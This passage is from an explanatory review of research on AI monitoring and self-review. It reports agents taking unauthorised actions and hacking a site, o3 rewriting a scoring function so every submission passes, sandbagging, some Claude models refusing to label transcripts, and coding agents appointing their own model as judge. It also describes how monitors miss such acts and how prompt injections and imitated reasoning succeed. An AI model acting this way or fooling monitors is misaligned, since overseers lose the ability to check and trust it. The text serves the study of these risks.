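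Tsui compared each model's activations for the same error in the two positions and calculated a direction from the difference. Steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B away from the "assistant's turn" end of this direction made them correct more errors in their own turns. Steering with a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. The direction also worked on problem sets that Tsui had not used to calculate it. Because the two versions of each problem differed only in the role tag, Tsui describes the direction as representing a conversational role and does not claim that it represents authorship.

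Training seems to be partly responsible for the blind spot. Tsui found that common training datasets rarely contain phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

Models trained to reason step by step had little or no blind spot, but when Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning in the code-risk test, they found no consistent reduction in the bias. The two results are compatible. Reasoning models learn to catch mistakes while working towards an answer, but that may not make them stricter when they later rate a finished action. Khullar and colleagues did see the bias weaken with longer reasoning in some cases, and they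 suggest this was because the extra reasoning made the interaction more off-policy.

### Why a model might stand by its action

Khullar and colleagues compare their results with people's tendency to defend a choice because they made it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on factual questions that supports the comparison. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

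Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. On a very easy task, Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when its own correct answer was shown, so it was still using the question. A preference for consistency may do the most harm in uncertain cases, where the model has less reason to change its earlier answer.

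The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. Telling a model that it had not written an answer was therefore enough to remove the bias, although in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, telling a model that it had written a patch did little to create one. Attributing the action to someone else might not work on the inbox agent, because the rest of the conversation would contradict a statement that someone else had forwarded the email.

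How responsible a model appears to be for a choice may also matter. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that choice-supportive bias increases when agents perceive that they are in control, and varies greatly with the prompt and how much of the context remains.

Consistency alone doesn't explain why the coding effect was so much weaker for another model's patches, because a model that defended everything in its own turn should have defended those too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. This seems at odds with the near-chance results St. Amand and colleagues found when they asked models directly about single texts in the assistant's turn. But a model's activations can hold information that its answers leave out, so a model might respond differently to its own code without being able to identify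 it.

Alternatively, models may accept whatever is in their turn by default and become less likely to stick to it when it looks unlike something they would write. This would explain why, in Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 often abandoned an inserted preference without reporting that anything was wrong. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from recognition, since both predict that a model will be more lenient towards text it really wrote.

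An agent's earlier mistakes can also mislead it simply because they remain in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes how reasoning errors and false statements can spread from a model's past responses into later turns. This could make self-review worse in long conversations. This effect is a weaker explanation for Khullar and colleagues' results, because the model could see the action in every condition.

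None of these explanations requires a model to protect itself deliberately. Khullar and colleagues argue that a monitor can overlook its own harmful actions much as a monitor colluding with an agent would, but without intending to deceive. A developer who finds such leniency therefore can't treat it as proof of a hidden plan.

### Where the bias may not appear

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no such leniency in a simpler task. Four mid-tier models wrote texts that broke an instruction, such as a request to use only capital letters. The researchers then offered an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the problem. The model that wrote the text chose whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family was given the same choice in a new one.

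Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The comparison is rough because the other models varied greatly in strictness, and Guey and Bougault warn that it can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. The task may also leave little room for bias, because an edit shows the model exactly what to change, while a monitor has to find the fault itself and decide how serious it is.

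Khullar and colleagues' tasks were also simple and short. They did not test long, multi-turn sessions, or sessions in which software summarises the earlier conversation to save space. They also had few cases of a model taking an extremely harmful action in a natural setting. The bias might grow over a long session as an agent commits further to a plan, or shrink as the action becomes more distant, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

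### Moving the action to a new context

Khullar and colleagues say that developers can avoid this failure fairly easily by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. The main drawback is the extra computation, which is one reason some deployed systems ask for the review in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues advise developers of such systems not to rely mainly on stored examples when testing the monitor.

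A direct test of the remedy had weaker results than theirs suggest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to find them.

| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
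| Second review in the same session | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session. Song at first reported a clear advantage over a single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The model missed more than 70% of the planted errors under every type of review, so its ability to find errors mattered more than which session it used. Song's test may also understate the benefit of a fresh context, because Song planted the errors instead of using the model's own, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias weakest in such cases.

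A reviewer of the inbox agent would need the whole transcript, not just the finished work, to check who asked for the forwarding. The developer should put the transcript in the user's turn as material for review. Putting the agent's messages in the assistant's turn would recreate the layout that produced the bias in the original conversation.

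## Self-review in use at AI companies

Anthropic has its Claude models review each other's work and their own. When it tests a new model, a Claude model grades the finished transcripts. When customers use Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to rate each conversation on the spot, which costs much less. A separate grader avoids the effect of position, but it is still a Claude model grading Claude's work.

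### Testing Claude for favouritism

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on abilities and safety tests, with each major model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic explains that its automated audits of a model's behaviour depend on Claude models to grade transcripts accurately. A grader that recognised a transcript as Claude's might grade it too leniently, deliberately or by accident.

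To measure this, Anthropic had a small, weaker model write artificial transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another frontier model, and the tested model then scored how safely the agent had behaved. Anthropic chose a writer that was not among the tested models so that no grader would be reading its own writing.

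| Grader | Extra leniency when the prompt named Claude as the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the system prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions of the test, but less than for Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

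A shift of 0.2 points would rarely move a transcript across a threshold. But these figures are averages, which can hide rare, large effects. If a grader showed no favouritism on 98 of 100 transcripts and scored the other two 10 points more leniently, its average favouritism would also be 0.2. The confidential email simulation produced swings of nearly 10 points.

Anthropic's test also leaves out the conditions in which other experiments found the most leniency. It names the author in the prompt, and Khullar and colleagues found that this has a much weaker effect than placing the material in the assistant's turn. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be lenient when it rates its own actions in its own conversation.

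That gap matters less for Anthropic's audits, where the grader reads a finished transcript from outside. The other omission matters more because a Claude model wrote the transcript in a real audit, so it may contain misunderstandings that the grader shares. Anthropic excluded this possibility to isolate the effect of the label. A broader test would take real transcripts from several companies' models, have people mark the unacceptable actions, and compare how many a Claude grader misses in each company's transcripts.

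The graders can at least connect the label "Claude" with themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt identifying them. The models identified with their family but could not identify their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or version. Anthropic's test therefore measures favouritism towards Claude models in general, which is also the risk in its audits.

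Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation but got quite different results, so a newer model may not match the latest good score. Anthropic still covers the subject in its system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for the model Anthropic released in November 2026, lists a section on self-serving bias.

### Claude models as evaluators of Claude

Some critics worry more about how much of the evaluation Claude does than about favouritism. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's card, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the work. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it.

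*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of a later card. The evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's favouritism test can't resolve the concern about shared assumptions, because it measures only the effect of the author's name.

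In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude review a draft of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's models, and it included the review in the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models at the centre of the report, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos 5 began the review by disclosing its conflict of interest and finished in 24 minutes.

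Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, just as warning Barzdukas and colleagues' judge about self-preference didn't eliminate the bias. A review like this can still be useful because the reviewer can search far more internal material than a person could in the same time, and a person can confirm any omission it finds by looking up the document. Readers learn much less from a review that finds nothing, since they can't tell whether the draft was honest or the reviewer was lenient or careless.

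### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic's largest use of self-review is catching misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

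Users do not see this exchange. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026), a more detailed Chinese news article on the system, adds that the exchange stays out of the rest of the conversation. An assessment therefore can't influence Claude's later replies.

Self-review is attractive mainly because it takes less computation than using a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's other detection systems as classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation in real time. A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, along with any rules in its prompt. The model that held the conversation has already processed it and stored the intermediate results in a KV cache, so it can continue without starting over.

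In a 20,000-token conversation, a separate classifier must process every token, while self-assessment only has to process the new instruction and produce a short answer, perhaps 100 tokens in all. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation that Claude's replies require, while some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

A short instruction is enough because Anthropic trained Claude to apply its rules from memory. 凤凰网 describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to copy. Claude was trained only on the assessments, not on the rest of each conversation, so that it would not also learn from the harmful requests. In the second stage, Claude practised in simulated conversations. It scored higher for using the right format, correctly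 identifying violations, their categories and any refusal, and giving each case a priority close to the stronger model's.

### How many cases it catches

Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another model, so harmful conversations that both models miss do not lower them. A student model that learns from a stronger model can also learn to miss the same cases.

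A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most conversations are harmless. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations out of a million.

| | Conversations | Flagged by self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger classifier would flag | 1,000 | 780 |
| The stronger classifier would not flag | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,770 |

Only about 7% of the flags would be on conversations that the stronger classifier also labels harmful, so a person who read them in random order would spend most of the day on false alarms. The priority score helps, as does looking at whole accounts. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to Anthropic's safety staff.

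Grouping works because repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single one. If a harmless account has 50 conversations in a day and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is only about 1.4%. That chance rises above 99.9% for an account that makes harmful requests in 10 of its 50 conversations, if the system catches each with a probability of 78%. These figures hold only if errors are independent, which they often won't be. A security researcher, for example, might trigger the same false flag all day. For such customers, Anthropic can add a note to the instruction, listing the work they have permission to do.

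The ability improves greatly with model size. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes at the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The 96% must come from a different test than Fable 5's 78%, so the two aren't comparable. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, the trained model caught nearly as many of those cases as before, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics.

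Self-assessment works less well for instantly blocking harmful conversations. In Anthropic's tests, blocking conversations based on its verdicts lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. One reason is that attackers who are blocked know they have been detected and can learn from that, while an overnight review gives them no such signal.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic to improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives examples:

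- More than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse came from a single business customer. Anthropic reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.
- In September, the system led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to automate investment scams that begin with a false romance.
- The system has flagged attempts at prompt injection, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning in order to train other models.
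- In some agent applications, Claude had taken actions that the user had not authorised, and its self-assessment recorded them.

These discoveries show that self-assessment is worth running alongside other methods. They can't show how much harm every method missed.

### Whether the known bias applies

Anthropic's self-assessment has the same layout as Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn form. But they asked models to rate their own actions, while Anthropic mainly asks whether the user wanted something harmful. The user wrote the request, so a model's tendency to defend its own work should matter less.

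It could still matter when Claude has helped. Calling a request harmful is consistent with having refused it, but if Claude complied, that verdict implies its own reply was a mistake. A model that tends to stand by its actions may then be more likely to rate the request as harmless. These conversations are also the more damaging ones, since the user got what they asked for. Whatever persuaded Claude to help is still present when it assesses the request.

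Anthropic's training probably reduces the problem. The stronger model assessed the example conversations from outside, so Claude learned to judge conversations it is part of as an outside reviewer would. How well this works may depend on who wrote the replies in those examples. If another model wrote them, the bias might never appear during training, since it was weak for other models' code. A developer could test this by comparing how often the system misses harmful conversations when Claude refused and when it helped, then giving the same conversations to a fresh copy of the same model.

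The bias fully applies when Claude reports its own unauthorised actions. The system has recorded some of these actions, which is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from the recorded cases alone. The reports could also be deliberately deceptive. As 凤凰网 points out, a model that had learned to mislead users in its answers could do the same in its assessments.

OpenAI's "confessions" training aims at this harder problem by teaching a model to report its own misconduct. Like self-assessment, it gets a report from the model that did the work, but this report is harder to check. A stronger model can read a harmful request in the conversation, whereas an agent may skip a step or make up a result in a conversation that looks normal. The trainer then has less to compare the report with and depends more on the model's own account. For the inbox agent, self-assessment would be a reasonable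 way to notice a user who asks for help with a scam, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to find out that the agent forwarded a confidential email.

### AI agents as investigators

Outside investigators also depend on AI reviewers, because agents produce far more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a swarm of AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission.

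If each transcript were only a million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and more than 30 working years to read them all. METR had AI agents do most of the reading. It spent about $400,000 on the agents and had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and later to 400 million.

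METR called the agents "often-unreliable" and warned that they might have made errors its staff had not caught, and that their biases had probably influenced the staff's own impressions. It also had no protection against agents deliberately misreporting what they read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did at least some of the reading, was made by OpenAI, whose systems METR was investigating.

METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. This is especially relevant to monitoring because a transcript that includes an agent's reasoning gives the agent's justification for each step, and a reader who accepts the justifications will probably accept the actions too. For example, the inbox agent might write that the manager wants an outside partner kept informed, and then forward the confidential email. A reviewer who believes the agent's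 explanation without checking the manager's message will miss that the manager asked only for a summary.

A fresh context does not solve this problem, because the new context still includes the agent's reasoning. The problem can also arise when the reviewer comes from a different model family, although shared habits of thought might make the reasoning more convincing. METR noticed the problem during an investigation rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of shared habits of thought. Hiding the reasoning would address the problem, but the reviewer would then miss the admissions of misconduct that agents sometimes make there.

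### Measuring how well AI auditors work

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on MALT, a METR collection of transcripts from frontier models working on test problems. Human reviewers had already labelled cases of misbehaviour in the transcripts. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding how capable it is). The sandbagging figure is a weaker guide to real cases, because researchers had typically produced that behavior by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instructions out of its reasoning.

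Some of the cheating was easy to recognise. OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest and found that it shared some software with the grading system. It changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would produce a score of 100%. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was cheating, but the auditors missed some less obvious cases.

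Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording to compare their results with the original study. A developer who uses a newer model as a monitor needs to check for refusals and decide how the system should respond to them. If the software records a refusal as "no alarm", the monitor will be least useful on the transcripts that most need attention.

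Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable for catching nearly every case, because the number of false alarms grows too large. They consider them extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that a researcher who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them:

$$p = \frac{f - b}{d - b}$$

Here *p* is the true share of bad transcripts, *f* is the share the auditor flags, *d* is the share of bad transcripts it detects, and *b* is its false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor detects 80% of bad transcripts, has a false-positive rate of 5%, and flags 65 transcripts out of 1,000. Then *p* is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, or about 20 transcripts. This estimate of the total is right even though the auditor found only 16 of the bad transcripts and raised 49 false alarms.

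The correction fails if the auditor is more lenient towards some agents than others. Suppose it detects only 50% of the bad transcripts when they come from its own company's model. It would then flag 59 of the 1,000, and the formula would give 1.2% instead of 2%. In a comparison between companies, the auditor's own company would look much safer than it was. Hall and Thompson concentrated on accuracy and have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, so their tests don't settle whether this happens.

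### Which model gets the job of reviewer

*The Quiet Bundling*, an earlier study in the same newsletter, Free Systems, looked for company favouritism in coding agents. It reports three experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

In the first experiment, both agents graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, which the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, to Codex, to a human programmer or to no one. The researchers found no meaningful favouritism towards the agent's own company. Claude gave about the same grades to code under either company's name, while Codex slightly preferred code labelled as its own to code labelled as Claude's. Both agents gave the highest grades to code labelled as human-written. Like Anthropic's test, this experiment measured only the effect of a stated label, so it is weak evidence of how the agents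 would grade code they had actually written.

The favouritism appeared when the agents had to choose a model for a job. When asked to add an AI feature to a program, Claude used Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. In the third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for serious matters such as certifying elections, settling contract disputes and reviewing AI safety. When they were free to choose the judge, both almost always chose their own model.

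A recommendation in the prompt could change Codex's choices, but not Claude's. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code appointed itself judge 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. When the researchers ran the same model without the Claude Code software, the figure fell to 7% and the model's preference for Anthropic's software disappeared. Claude Code gives the model a system prompt and a list of skills, one of which covers building with Anthropic's models. In the software experiment, Opus 4.6 cited that skill in its reasoning as a reason for choosing Anthropic. The researchers found no such explanation for its choice of judge, but they suspect a similar influence.

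A developer who asks a coding agent to build a monitoring system may therefore get one that uses the agent's own model as the monitor, without anyone having chosen it. Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards Claude when its system prompt reminded it that it was Claude, and Opus 4.6 made different choices inside Claude Code. Testing the model on its own can miss both effects, so developers need to test a monitor for favouritism with the system prompt and surrounding software it will have in use.

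## Text that passes for a system message or for the model's own reasoning

Developers train models to give system prompts more weight than most of what they read, which is partly why a system prompt can change a model's behaviour so much. If a line in an email could pass for a system message, or for a conclusion the model had already reached, the model would give it authority that its sender doesn't have.

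### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injection works because models often give a company's system prompt no more priority than text from a stranger's web page. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an early version of the ranking by role in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Their hierarchy ranked the model's own outputs below user messages and above tool outputs.

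A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A customer can ask a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, but not to act as a gardening adviser. To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. By the same rule, the inbox agent should write the summary it would have written without the planted line in the email.

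This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much harder to mislead, including by kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. But the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

OpenAI later gave developers their own level in the instruction hierarchy. In an example from its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to an equation. The tutor should help the student work through it instead.

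In 2025, Zheng and colleagues trained models on conflicts that a program could grade. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes their approach as treating the hierarchy as a reasoning problem. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues criticise the approach because its tasks were often difficult, so a model could fail even if it understood the hierarchy. Their own training at OpenAI uses simple rules, such as answering only in valid JSON (a data format), and a short program checks whether the model obeyed. A second model keeps looking for lower-ranked messages that make the first model break the rule. In some tasks refusing counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

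Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy precisely. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that the *i*-th role's instructions allow, starting from the highest rank:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each role narrows the responses that the roles above it left open, and the model skips any role whose instructions would leave none. In the inbox, the company's rule excludes every response that sends project details outside, so the model skips the planted line. Read literally, though, the formula would let an email add any instruction that no higher role had excluded, such as a request to praise a certain supplier in the summary. Wallace and colleagues treat web pages more strictly, and the *Model Spec* gives tool text no authority.

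| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Average on 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's stored prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's older o1 model in chat | 71% | 66% |

The trained model had a perfect score on stored attacks but was still vulnerable to people who adapt. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to keep refining their attacks, which succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a copy of the trained model also checked each response for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. That is encouraging for monitors, even ones that share the agent's model, but the drop was from roughly 31 successes to 19 and could be partly due to chance.

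Other models follow the hierarchy much less consistently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions on matters such as formatting. Some favoured the system's instruction, some the user's, and for others the channel made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight. Tests of agents can also be unrealistic. IHEval covers tool outputs as well as system and user messages, but *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that it supplies the tool calls and their results in advance, so the model never chooses its own actions.

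### Why a model can fail to follow a tag

A model reads a role tag along with the rest of its input and has to learn from examples what the tag means. The tag itself blocks nothing, unlike an operating system, which enforces permissions by blocking programs that lack them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why that learning can go wrong. The correct rule is simply to find the most recent genuine marker and read the role next to it. Developers reserve these markers, so an email or a web page can't contain a real one. The researchers proved that a model with only two layers could follow this rule.

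In ordinary training data, users mostly write requests and tools mostly return data, so a model that guesses the role from the content will nearly always be right. Training therefore does little to teach it the secure rule, which is to read the role from the tag. The two rules give different answers only when content and tag disagree, which happens in prompt injections but rarely in ordinary conversations.

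Edelman and colleagues tested which rules models had learned by showing them conversations with misleading cues and asking which role a passage came from. Misleading structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. A developer who tested only one kind of cue could wrongly conclude that a model relies on its tags.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

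A model's answer about a passage's source may not match how it processed the passage, so Ye and colleagues looked at the model's activations. They built role probes, simple classifiers that use a token's activations to estimate which role the model assigns to it.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general text, mostly from the web, and put each one inside the tags for each of the five roles in turn, which gave about 1,250 examples per model. In ordinary conversations, user text has both a user tag and a user's style, so a probe could learn the style instead of the tag. Here the words were the same under every tag, and the researchers also controlled for position, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

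For each token, the probe calculates a score $s_r$ for every role *r* from the activations *h*, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{s_r}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

If a token scores 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for the other three roles, its probability for reasoning is 20.1/25.8, or 78%. Ye and colleagues call this number the token's "CoTness", after chain of thought, another name for a model's reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the equivalent probabilities for the user and tool roles.

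They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags.

| Original text | Role measured | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
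| The model's replies | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column of results shows that the probes work on real dialogue, which was not in their training data. The second shows, more surprisingly, that they still work once the tags are removed. They were trained only on the effect of tags, so the style of the text must have a similar effect on the activations. In the last run, the reasoning had a user tag, but its Userness was only 2%.

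One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. This time they moved everything into tool tags, where a command hidden in an email would also appear.

| Model | Userness of user text, correct tag | Userness under a tool tag | Toolness under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
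| Nemotron-3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

For system messages, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input registered as system text at close to 100%, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens in registered at only about 5%. On 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the balance between the system and user readings predicted which instruction would win with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone.

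### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues call this mismatch role confusion and argue that it causes prompt injection. To test this, they hid the same command to leak a file in web pages that an agent based on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. Across 1,000 trials, they changed only the text around the command and measured the command's Userness before the model responded. The agent leaked the file in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

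Because the wording around the command might have made some attacks more effective for other reasons, Ye and colleagues adjusted for the role that the wording claimed. Userness still predicted success. In their fitted model, a 10-percentage-point increase in Userness raised the odds of a leak by about 80%. A model can similarly trust text that imitates its reasoning as much as it trusts its own reasoning. Across 626 attempts, the success rate of such imitations rose from 9% to 90% as measured CoTness increased.

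### Whether a probe shows what a model believes

The probe has to divide 100% among five roles, so it can't show that a text both sounds like a user and has a tool tag, even if the model's activations contain both facts. The tags did have some effect: the Toolness of user text in gpt-oss-20b rose from 0% to 9.3% when its tag changed. The readings are good evidence that style and tags affect the same internal signal, and that style affects it more. Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model goes beyond this evidence.

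It is also unclear whether the signal controls behaviour. Ackerman and Panickssery could make a model claim or deny having written a text by steering along their authorship direction, but steering has not worked reliably for roles. Charles Ye, replying to critics online as charlescye, says some early results looked good but did not hold up. He describes the probe's directions as measuring effects of the model's perception of roles, not causing it.

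The causal claim therefore depends on the design of the leak experiment. Ye argues that a hidden third factor would have to respond to real tags and to claims about the speaker, and also affect whether the model obeys. He considers anything that does all this to be the perception of roles or part of it. The argument is reasonable, but the surrounding text might also have made the command easier to notice, which could increase obedience on its own. Ye accepts that the experiment with imitated reasoning is harder to interpret, because rewording a passage changes many things at once.

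Edelman and colleagues offer independent evidence that models that obey an injection also seem to hold something like a mistaken belief about who sent it. When asked who had sent each part of a tool result, the models answered wrongly if and only if that part was an injection that had fooled them.

But a model can also recognise an injection and follow it anyway. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3 8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting an attack and resisting it in Qwen3 4B. Early layers showed whether an attack was present, but changing the activations had almost no effect on compliance before layer 19.

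Gupta and Tembey compared five methods of detecting injections from activations on two newer open models. They calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. Three of the methods show the pattern.

| What the detector measures | Qwen3.6, succeeded | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, succeeded | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
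| Perceived role | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Role confusion was greater in successful attacks, as Ye and colleagues' theory predicts, but attention was a better predictor of success. The detector trained to notice injections was best at finding those that failed. A developer who judged it by its average score could end up with a detector that mostly flags attacks the model already resists.

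### Whether newer models do better

Ye and colleagues tested imitated reasoning on models from 2025. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in a later essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own but still don't perceive roles correctly. Ye has also informally observed that models good at detecting a prefill tend to resist prompt injection.

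This defence could make monitoring less effective. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on the agent acting on that reasoning. If training teaches a model to distrust its own reasoning, the reasoning becomes less useful for predicting what the model will do next. Ye raises this concern but has not measured the effect.

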